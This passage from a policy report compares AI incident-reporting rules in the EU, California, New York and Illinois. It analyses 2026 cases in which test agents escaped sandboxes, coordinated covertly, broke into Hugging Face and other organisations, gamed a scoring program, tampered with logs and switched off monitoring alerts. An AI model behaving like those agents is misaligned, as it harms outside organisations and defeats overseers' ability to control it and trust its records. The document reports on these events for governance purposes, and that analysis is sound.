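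| New York; enacted, from 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Frontier developer to DIGIT | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger, to a suitable authority | Exempt from public records law | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only |
| Illinois; enacted, from 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Frontier developer to the emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger, to a suitable authority | Exempt from public records law | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only |

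### Proposals for wider triggers

Two American proposals would require reports of dangerous events that have not hurt anyone. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman from Texas, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in June 2026. His announcement in the Gladewater Mirror explains that the Department of Commerce would designate models whose capabilities pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Their developers would then have seven days to report any of the following:

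- a model trying to evade human oversight or resist being shut down;
- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft;
- capabilities that could enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- evidence that a model can autonomously speed up the development of more powerful AI;
- other risks, including chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats.

Commerce would have to notify congressional leaders of the most serious reports within 48 hours. Unusually, the bill covers what a model can do as well as what it has done. A good result on a hacking test could be reportable even if the model was never released. Officials would learn of dangers early, but if Commerce set the reporting thresholds too low, they would receive a report for nearly every new model. The bill requires Commerce to consult developers, researchers and security experts on the thresholds.

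California's November 2026 report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends that developers report any loss of control, whether or not it injures anyone. According to CalMatters, it also recommends expanding incident reporting generally and cutting the state's deadline for critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with the Legislature to put "full incident reporting" into law. If the Legislature adopts these recommendations, California's deadline would go from the slowest of the three states to the fastest, and the state would require reports of many events that New York and Illinois do not cover.

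### What a company would file after one event

Suppose a large American developer sells a frontier model in the EU and all three states, and also uses it internally to run software agents. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, its engineers find that one agent has escaped their control, broken into a Belgian hospital's network and disabled the system that dispenses drugs. A patient has died as a result. The developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice, and the laws have not changed since December 2026.

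| Latest time | Recipient | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m. | Police or another suitable authority | The agent is still active and other patients are in imminent danger |
| Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | New York's DIGIT; Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general | Loss of control that caused a death |
| Saturday 6 March | The EU's AI Office | Serious cybersecurity breach (the death alone would allow until 11 March) |
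| Tuesday 16 March | California's Office of Emergency Services | Loss of control that caused a death |

The American duties still apply even though the incident took place in Belgium, because they concern the developer's model and not the victim's location. New York's law, for instance, covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. The company would not need to file an Article 73 report, because the high-risk rules would not yet apply. It would have to keep updating the AI Office, and any assessment it made of the risk from its internal agents would go into its next quarterly summaries. If the agent had exposed patients' records, EU data protection law could require a separate notification within 72 hours.

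If the hospital's staff noticed the intrusion in time and nobody was hurt, the AI Office should still receive a report of a serious cybersecurity breach. The three states would receive one only if the agent had deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent that got in because no control blocked it would not qualify. Moran's bill would probably require a report, since the agent had evaded human oversight, and California's proposed rule would certainly cover the loss of control.

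### Should the rules be the same everywhere?

Developers have reason to want a single rule, because in the first days of an emergency the people who understand what went wrong are also the people trying to stop it, and each additional report takes some of their time. The reporting periods also start at different moments. An engineer may have enough evidence for a "reasonable belief" on Monday, while the company's lawyers think it only "discovered" the incident on Friday. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, calls the New York law "another unique state standard".

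Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the California, New York and Illinois laws use the same core template. They require almost identical details, so a developer could write one report within 72 hours and send it to all three states. California's longer deadline adds no work if the company has already written the report for New York. Differences in definition add more work, because lawyers have to decide separately whether each one covers the event.

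Governments would also benefit from more coordination, because three companies might each report a similar failure to a different state and no official would see the pattern. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. New York's statute lets DIGIT share reports with other governmental bodies and keeps the shared reports confidential.

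The state laws would also let each state accept compliance with a federal reporting law instead, if Congress passed one that was equivalent or stricter. New York would still require a copy of every federal report. Deciding whether a federal law is equivalent or stricter could be difficult. Moran's bill, for example, sets a seven-day deadline, which is shorter than California's current one but longer than those of New York and Illinois, and its triggers are much broader than any of theirs. The engrossed Illinois bill also requires the federal law to mandate independent audits, which Moran's announcement does not mention.

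The argument against harmonising is that governments may agree on the weakest rule. New York, for example, removed the triggers that did not require injury when it aligned its definition with California's. Separate laws also let states try different approaches, and a second recipient may act on a report that the first ignored. A federal law that replaced the state duties would end both advantages. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order that called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and told the Department of Justice to challenge conflicting state laws, so a weak federal replacement is a realistic possibility.

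A common form and a shared channel would eliminate most of the duplicated work without requiring governments to agree on everything. A common definition would be worth having only if it included escapes and thefts that had not yet hurt anyone. Until legislators agree on such a definition, it seems better to let California widen its own than to hold it to the one all three states now share.

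## Would the reporting rules have caught the AI incidents of 2026?

The reporting rules would mostly not have caught them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and kept up the attack for more than two days. California's reporting law was in force, but it did not require OpenAI to report the attack, mainly because nobody was hurt. OpenAI did notify the EU, and the public found out from the two companies.

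### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no route to the open internet. Most of the agents' actions came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

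| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed or responded |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs start leaving each other messages on an internal server, and by 26 May some have reached the internet | An internal OpenAI team sees some of this activity |
| 27 June | Agents scan OpenAI's research network during a test | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
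| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the internal server, over which they have gained administrator control | OpenAI takes the server offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests | – |
| 8–9 July | Agents reach the internet again | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and stops it |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it | OpenAI gets in touch the next day, as a worried customer |
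| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates a new alert and finds the connection | OpenAI informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | – |

OpenAI discovered its own role partly by luck. Its staff found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because of the attack, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.

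The agents had run their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. They had also used an account at another company for storage. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the technical report as an account of missed warnings. OpenAI partly conceded this, writing that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. They didn't, partly because the managers responsible for incident response had not understood in early July that the agents were communicating with each other, although another team had seen them do so in May. OpenAI also concluded that the monitoring it applies to its commercial products would have flagged the attack, but it had not been using that monitoring in the tests.

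### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, each supposedly isolated, had used the message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Greenblatt adds in a separate summary that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the cheat, and tried to tamper with logs while doing so. The investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked, whereas early accounts said they wanted to steal the test answers.

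OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. According to Greenblatt, it covered 7 to 13 July. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), a news report from the San Francisco site Mission Local, gives a longer period, from 26 June to 13 July. Both periods leave out the events of May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively the company had responded. Their report is good evidence about what the agents did, but it cannot show whether OpenAI's staff should have stopped them sooner, which is what a regulator would most want to know.

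### Why California did not require a report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. His claim can be checked against each of the law's four triggers.

**Access to a model's weights.** This trigger requires death or bodily injury. The agents attacked Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's own research servers, but as far as OpenAI's report shows, nobody stole a frontier model's weights.

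The law lists a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight as one route to catastrophe, but the harm was far below the scale the law requires.

**Loss of control.** OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents, but this trigger again requires death or bodily injury, which was the only requirement missing.

**Deception.** This is the only trigger that does not require harm. The agents tried to tamper with logs, which could count as deceiving the developer to get around its monitoring. The law excludes only tests designed to provoke this sort of deception, and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstates the exclusion when it says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the deception must also show a materially increased risk of catastrophe.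 OpenAI could argue that its agents were trying to fool a scoring program and that this is little evidence of a risk of mass death. A critic could reply that software which breaks out, recruits hundreds of copies and alters records is just what the legislators had in mind. Lawyers could reasonably disagree on this point, whereas the other three triggers clearly did not apply.

The injury requirement was a late and deliberate choice. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for members shortly before the final votes, lists a recent amendment that limited certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Another removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

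California might still have learned something from OpenAI's quarterly summaries of internal risk. But SB 53 requires developers to summarize only the assessments they have made, and a company that did not yet understand why the message board mattered would probably not have assessed it.

### What the notification to the EU set in motion

OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research institute. It is debatable whether the AI Act itself required this. Nobody died or fell ill, Hugging Face recovered, and stolen code is not obviously "serious harm to property", though a leak of personal data might have counted as a breach of fundamental rights. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, is clearer because it adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the incidents that must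 be reported. If OpenAI first had evidence of its models' involvement on 20 July, the Code gave it until 25 July to report.

The Act regulates models that companies place on the EU market. GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial product, but the research model that did most of the damage was not. If only the research model had been involved, OpenAI would have had a better argument that it owed the EU no report.

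Under the Code, a developer that files a first report must follow it with regular updates and a final report. The first report also gave the AI Office a reason to use its enforcement powers, which started on 2 August, twelve days after OpenAI's public announcement. The unit responsible had 36 people at the time, according to The Next Web.

The notification did not trigger an independent investigation or, as GovAI points out, require OpenAI to share the lessons with other developers. OpenAI chose to do both to some extent, on its own terms.

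### How New York and Illinois would have treated it

The New York and Illinois laws would have led to the same result as California's if they had been in force, because they use the same triggers. Their 72-hour deadline would have started only if the regulator accepted the deception argument.

The original version of New York's law might have required OpenAI to file a report before the attack. Before the amendment of March 2026, the text covered critical failures of technical controls and models acting without a user's request, if they suggested a risk of critical harm. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. Had the original text been in force, a report on this could have been due by 8 July, three days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. A state office probably could not have prevented the attack at three days' notice, but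 it could have asked why OpenAI had restarted the tests on 7 July.

### Other incidents of 2026

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests (Fortune, 2026). Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the incidents back to April and attributes them to misconfigured evaluations. One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. California's law did not apply, because nobody was injured. The EU's rules covered those of the models that Anthropic sold in Europe. Under the Code, Anthropic would have had to report a serious breach of an outside company within five days of learning that its model was involved.

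Meta also disclosed unauthorised access by its models. Weeks earlier, in July, KQED had warned that Meta, Google DeepMind and others might have had incidents they had not disclosed.

OpenAI's agents had also taken over a dormant German wiki in May and used it to send each other messages. Reuters linked the company to the takeover in early September. OpenAI has since filed a report with the European Commission, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A Commission spokesperson confirmed the filing but would not say when it arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the requirement to report "without undue delay". The case is a useful test of that requirement because the takeover did little damage but was an early sign of the coordination that appeared on a much larger scale in July.

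US officials also learned late about an incident involving a portal for Medicare, the federal health insurance programme that mainly serves older people. The portal was accessed in June, but the government was not told until September. No AI law required anyone to report the incident sooner. Privacy law might have required it if patients' records had been exposed, but that duty depends on what data the portal revealed, not on how an AI system behaved.

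Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, raise a different problem because they had no victims. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the institute gave the model tasks in a fully simulated environment, with OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks turned off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the OECD's terms this is a hazard, and no current reporting duty covers it. There is a good case for publishing such results as test findings instead of reporting them as incidents, because otherwise evaluators would create reportable incidents by doing their job well.

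| Incident | How it came to light | Delay | AI-specific reporting duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face announced the attack, then OpenAI announced its own role | 3 days after the attack ended, then 8 days | California: no. EU: yes, under the Code |
| Anthropic's models and three organisations, from April | Anthropic disclosed it | Up to about 4 months | California: no. EU: probably, for models sold there |
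| German wiki, May | Reuters reported it | Over 3 months | California: no. EU: OpenAI filed a report, date not public |
| Medicare portal, June | The government was told in September | About 3 months | California: no. EU: doubtful |
| UK tests of Astra | The UK institute published the results | No outside victim to warn | None |

In the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases, the models were being tested rather than serving customers. They harmed outside organisations but injured no one, and the developers took days or months to notice the incidents or tell the public. SB 53 covers internal use, but its injury requirement excluded these cases.

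Shorter deadlines would not help much with slow discovery, because California's 15-day deadline starts only when a developer discovers an incident. OpenAI took 12 days to connect the agents' escape on 8 July with the attack. Requiring companies to report smaller, earlier failures would give them a stronger reason to investigate those failures properly.

### Was the threshold too high?

The Office of Emergency Services defends the threshold. Its spokesperson said in a statement to Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Companies deal with attempted intrusions all the time, and an agency that received a report on each one could miss a serious one. Supporters can also point out that OpenAI went public anyway, a day after making the connection and two weeks sooner than SB 53 would have required.

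The second argument is weaker than it looks. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence, so staying silent would have been risky for OpenAI whatever the law required. In another incident, the victim was a dormant wiki and nobody was in a position to raise the alarm. The public learned about that incident months later, from journalists.

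Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, has become more critical of the compromise behind it. In July he told KQED that he still considered the law strong, but that the work was not finished. In September he told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident, and that those who had dismissed his warnings as science fiction were wrong. He is probably right about the coverage, because SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours when a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could still have disputed that the risk had demonstrably increased, as it could under SB 53's deception trigger. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, added that the bill's mandatory audits could have begun to address such failures before they happened.

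Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, said they did not regret doing so. Khanna wants a federal institute to regulate the training methods that he blames for the attack. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

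In late August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, reports that the company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. The headline overstates the reversal, because the bill OpenAI had openly opposed was SB 1047. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* notes that OpenAI's 2025 letter to the Governor asked for state rules to match federal and international ones but did not mention SB 53.

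The proposal would be useful, but it would not by itself have made the July attack reportable. Developers would have to watch for more kinds of behaviour, but the injury requirement would remain unless legislators changed it too. The definition would also exclude the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own server, which began on 26 June, because no third party was involved.

### The inquiries and California's lawsuit

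The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. An FTC official confirmed the inquiry to Reuters on 30 September. Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so it was not simply a response to the attack. Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry into the attack in September. A coalition of 15 states has also demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

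California has gone furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in October and sued it in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. His two claims rest on general state law, not on SB 53's incident rules. He alleges that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems. He also alleges that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

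The complaint describes the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that OpenAI had told Bonta's office about more than 80 losses of control during testing, which is not the same as 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta alleges that in one of the incidents, in June, OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites. The figure is also relevant to the argument about trivial reports, because eighty reports from one company would have meant real work for the Office of Emergency Services, but probably not an unmanageable amount.

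Bonta also notes that in early October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If agents did this by deceiving the company outside a test, and in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe, SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report it to the state even though nobody was hurt.

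OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out one company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Bonta is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, though courts can count violations in other ways. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and is seeking an order requiring it to change how it tests its models. If granted, that order could have a larger effect than the penalties, and California would have obtained it even though SB 53's reporting duty never applied.

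## What should a mandatory incident report capture?

Wider reporting duties would bring authorities more reports, but a report on the right event can still omit the most important fact. A useful report records what the system did from start to finish, which version did it, how people responded and how often the system runs without trouble. The company must also keep the raw data so that an investigator can check its account. Aviation, automated driving and medical devices show what happens when any of these is missing.

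### What aviation learned about getting people to report

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

The US aviation regulator, the FAA, started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots hesitated to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power over them, took over the reports in 1976. Under the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), NASA's analysts may phone the sender of a report before they remove all names from it. If the sender filed within ten days, the FAA waives fines and suspensions for an unintended violation, though not for crimes or accidents.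 ASRS now receives around 100,000 reports a year.

Incident reporting in Denmark fell after safety reports lost their confidentiality. In 1997, freedom of information law forced the aviation regulator to reveal the contents of these reports. Airlines and other operators protested, and accident investigators stopped passing on extra information. By 1998 the number of reports was half that of 1996, according to the Civil Aviation Administration, Denmark (2007). Under a new law that took effect in August 2001, pilots and air traffic controllers must report but have immunity for the events they disclose, and breaching a report's confidentiality is an offence, according to *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*. The figures usually quoted for Danish air traffic control are about 15 reports a year before the law and more than 900 in the first year after it.

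Dutch prosecutors charged three controllers after a Delta Air Lines jet had to abandon its take-off in 1998 because another aircraft was crossing the runway. The court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Reports from Dutch controllers still fell by 50%, Moxon wrote in Flight International. *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* describes the same pattern more widely, with a huge increase in reports wherever a reporting system became confidential.

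All this is good evidence that protection increases reporting, but the evidence that reporting makes flying safer is weaker. Denmark's paper for ICAO, the UN aviation agency, explains that the new reports revealed many situations in which an aircraft or vehicle could have strayed onto a runway, and that the regulator and service providers took action. That could plausibly reduce accidents, but the paper gives evidence only of the action, not of its effect on accidents. According to AeroSafety World (2007), the British regulator "believes" that its compulsory scheme has made a real contribution to safety. *AI Incident Reporting*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits ASRS with drastically reducing the US fatality rate around the time of its launch. But in the same years US airlines were installing ground-proximity alarms, which prevent the kind of crash that killed the TWA passengers.

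### Cruise's missing twenty feet

Since June 2021, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. Its Standing General Order covers crashes in which the system was active in the 30 seconds before the crash, including those of test vehicles on public roads. At first, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 extended this to five days, introduced a $1,000 damage threshold for minor crashes of automated vehicles, and stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes whose only notable result was a towed car. These changes reduced paperwork, but officials now receive reports later and on fewer crashes.

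On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then mistook the collision for a side impact, and the car pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise's written reports to NHTSA described the collision but not the dragging, although many of its staff already knew about it. In meetings, employees played officials a video and expected them to notice the dragging themselves. A poor internet connection kept some officials from seeing the video clearly, according to the law firm Cruise hired to investigate. California's motor vehicle department learned of the dragging from another agency, obtained the full video and suspended Cruise's driverless permits. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. It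 also paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting it had filed a false report.

A specific question about what the vehicle did after the first impact, or a duty to attach the complete video, would have made the omission much harder. A general "what happened" field would not have helped, because NHTSA already required a written account of each crash. The case also shows why any scheme that protects people who report must keep penalties for false reports.

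### Forms designed for broken hardware

Manufacturers and hospitals in the United States report harm from medical devices to the FDA. In *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices* (2025), Boris Babic and colleagues examined reports on about 950 devices with AI functions. They found that a few products accounted for most of the reports, that information was often missing, and that the system was inadequate for judging whether AI devices are safe.

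The form's main categories are death, injury and malfunction, which suit a pump that stops working, but an AI program can harm patients while running as its makers intended. A hospital may start using it on older patients than those in the training data. The signs of a disease may change, as they can when a new virus spreads. Or the program may give very different results for two nearly identical patients. A doctor who notices a wrong diagnosis often won't know that one of these is the cause, and the form does little to help an investigator find out.

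### Three proposals for AI reports

The OECD paper *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes 29 items for incident reports, reduced from 88 possible items in four existing frameworks. Only seven are compulsory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection with the incident, the person reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm.

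In *AI Incidents*, written for the Georgetown University research centre CSET, Dixon and Frase (2025) propose requiring more technical detail, including a model card (a summary of a model's intended use and test results) and a datasheet on the training data. GovAI's seven recommendations, which Zaheed Kara wrote after the Hugging Face attack, focus on what should happen around the report, including preserving data, investigating independently and following up on repairs.

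| Question | OECD | CSET | GovAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports? | Anyone | Organisations must; others may | Developers of frontier models |
| Near misses | Accepted, as hazards | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Unsafe conditions before any event | Accepted, as hazards | Voluntary | No recommendation |
| Failures in testing | Within the definition of an incident if they cause harm | Within the definition if they cause or nearly cause harm | Explicitly compulsory |
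| Technical records | Optional fields | System card, model card and datasheet | Data that developers must preserve |
| Investigation | None proposed | An independent agency for significant incidents | Independent, for serious incidents and near misses |
| Legal protection | None proposed | None proposed | Trial of safe harbours |

The differences come largely from purpose. The OECD wants reports from many countries to be comparable, so it keeps the compulsory part short and lets governments add to it. CSET wants enough detail to find causes. GovAI is responding to attacks by AI agents whose developers did not realise what was happening, a problem that a better form alone would not have solved.

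### Near misses, tests and overload

The argument for reporting near misses is that they often have the same causes as accidents and differ only in luck. Dixon and Frase give the example of an automated car that runs a stop sign at an empty junction. Near misses are also more common than disasters, and they can reveal which safeguard worked.

It is difficult to decide which near misses should require a report. Dixon and Frase count an event as a near miss if chance prevented the harm or if something "intercepted" it. A chatbot's filters may intercept thousands of dangerous requests a day, and a report on each would be unnecessary. A more workable rule might require a report only when at least one safeguard had failed and either luck or the last remaining safeguard prevented the harm. That rule would cover the United crew's escape in 1974 but not a request that the first filter blocked.

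Too many reports could overwhelm a regulator, and Dixon and Frase cite this danger as a reason to leave general risks out of a compulsory scheme. Bommasani and colleagues also mention an estimate that administering compulsory reports would cost the US cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years, although they expect the benefits to be larger. But an agency can handle many reports if it doesn't treat them all alike. In aviation, ASRS analysts read every report and analyse only some of them in depth. NHTSA accepts monthly reports of minor automated-vehicle crashes. An AI regulator could require immediate notice of an escaped agent and a monthly summary of lesser failures.

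Testing needs a different limit, because a duty to report every failed test would give developers a reason to run easier ones. GovAI still wants reports to cover training, evaluation and internal use, because several of the 2026 incidents began there. One sensible rule would require a report if a test's effects left the test environment, or if the system defeated a control that the developer relied on elsewhere. Under this rule, a developer would not have to report an agent that broke into a dummy server, but would have to report one that reached the internet through a barrier that also protects the company's other work, even if the agent did nothing once it got there.

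### Who has to report

The developer is the obvious choice to report an incident, because it knows the model best and may see the same failure across many customers. But the company using the system usually sees the harm first. Victims know what happened to them but may not know that AI was involved. A cloud provider may notice strange activity on its servers without knowing which model caused it.

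Open-weight models make the gap larger. A developer can't see what happens when someone downloads its model and runs it on private machines. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that New York's law is too narrow for this reason. The paper cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models, running locally, could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. It also cites the hundreds of thousands of agent tools published by early 2026. Half of the downloaded tools were for use in unconstrained environments. A tool's danger depends on how independently it acts, what other software it can access and where it runs, and training compute doesn't measure any of these.

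Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting duties to cover the whole supply chain. They are right about the gap, but a uniform duty would heavily burden small organisations. A clinic can report that a program misjudged a patient, but it can't explain how the model was trained. Dixon and Frase's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024) suggests combining compulsory reports from organisations with voluntary ones and reports from citizens. Their later paper proposes a shorter form for the public. The company that turned the open model into a product could be required to explain the technology, with a shared case number linking its report to the clinic's.

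It would be reasonable to require a cloud provider to file a report when it shuts down an account because it suspects an AI-driven attack, and to keep the relevant records. Requiring providers to monitor everything that customers run would be intrusive and expensive. Provider reports would miss attacks that use models on private hardware, so reports from victims would still matter.

Without such duties, the public learns about incidents largely from journalists. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, collects reports of harms and near harms, and its editors review each entry. Classifying the entries, which editors and outside researchers do, takes work. By 2024, they had classified 214 incidents under CSET's scheme for describing harm, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). Dixon and Frase found that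 such databases seldom contain details of models, training data or tests, because news reports seldom do. The database is much more useful for finding out what kinds of harm occur than why they occur.

### A quick notice, then the evidence

An early report can warn other companies while an attack is still under way, but its first explanation may well be wrong. Most current AI laws and codes therefore set short deadlines and allow later corrections. The form should also let people mark a field as "not yet known", because an official can't tell from a blank field whether the company hasn't looked, doesn't know or prefers not to answer.

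The follow-up report should come with evidence, because a second deadline does not guarantee a better account. Cruise had ten days to complete its first report and still left out the dragging. GovAI recommends specifying which data frontier developers must preserve. For an AI agent, that data would include its instructions, the exact model version, the tools it used, the commands it ran and any messages it exchanged with other agents.

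Investigators can lose evidence if records aren't kept long enough. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, the cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and it recorded over the incident because nobody stopped it in time. Congress has since required recorders that keep 25 hours. AI logs can be enormous and may contain private conversations, so storing everything forever would create other risks. A company could delete routine logs after a fixed period but stop deleting them as soon as anyone suspects an incident.

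GovAI also wants more reliable attribution, the ability to trace an action to a particular agent and the company running it. Hugging Face could not do this when it announced the July attack. Identifying labels help with well-behaved agents, but a misbehaving agent might remove its label. Matias and Zhang add that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, can give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. Developers should therefore store logs where agents cannot change them, and investigators should not treat an agent's explanation as evidence of what it did.

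### Protection for people and companies

A mandatory report may force people to supply evidence against themselves. *Procedural Justice for All* describes the fear of this in European aviation and mentions an aircraft maintenance engineer who spent eight years fighting an attempt to hold him accountable for an accident. An engineer at an AI company who disabled an alarm by mistake could also have to choose between reporting it honestly and protecting themselves.

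But the Danish and American schemes protect individuals, while AI laws mostly require reports from companies. American law gives people, but not corporations, a right against self-incrimination. The difference also matters for fairness, because a controller who reports a mistake gains nothing from having made it, while a company may have saved money by skipping a safety test.

Developers are still reluctant to disclose information that could get them sued. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes a safe harbour, a rule that would protect companies from liability arising from the reports themselves. For a voluntary scheme, it also suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. Bommasani and colleagues cite low compliance with compulsory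 reporting of vaccine reactions, and think incentives of this kind can help.

The main objection to a safe harbour is that it could deny victims compensation. If an AI system used in a hospital injures a patient, the patient should still be able to get compensation even if the system's maker reported the injury promptly. A narrower safe harbour could bar the regulator from fining a company for an honest mistake that it reported on time, while leaving victims free to sue. It would not cover false reports, deliberate violations or the failure to repair a known fault. Employees who report honestly should have stronger protection than their employer, because they gain less from the violation and risk more by admitting it.

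Legal protection isn't enough if reporting seems pointless. *How to set up a reporting system* (Laursen, 2026), a set of slides for an ICAO workshop, lists other conditions, including a simple form, fair treatment of staff and encouragement from managers.

### Independent investigation

Most reports will not need an outside investigation, but for the worst incidents the company should not be the only one to decide what went wrong. CSET's model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US plane crashes. The NTSB is separate from the aviation regulator, the FAA, so it can criticise the FAA as well as the airline. It cannot issue fines, and US law keeps its conclusions about the cause out of lawsuits for damages. Manufacturers send experts to help establish the facts but do not write the findings.

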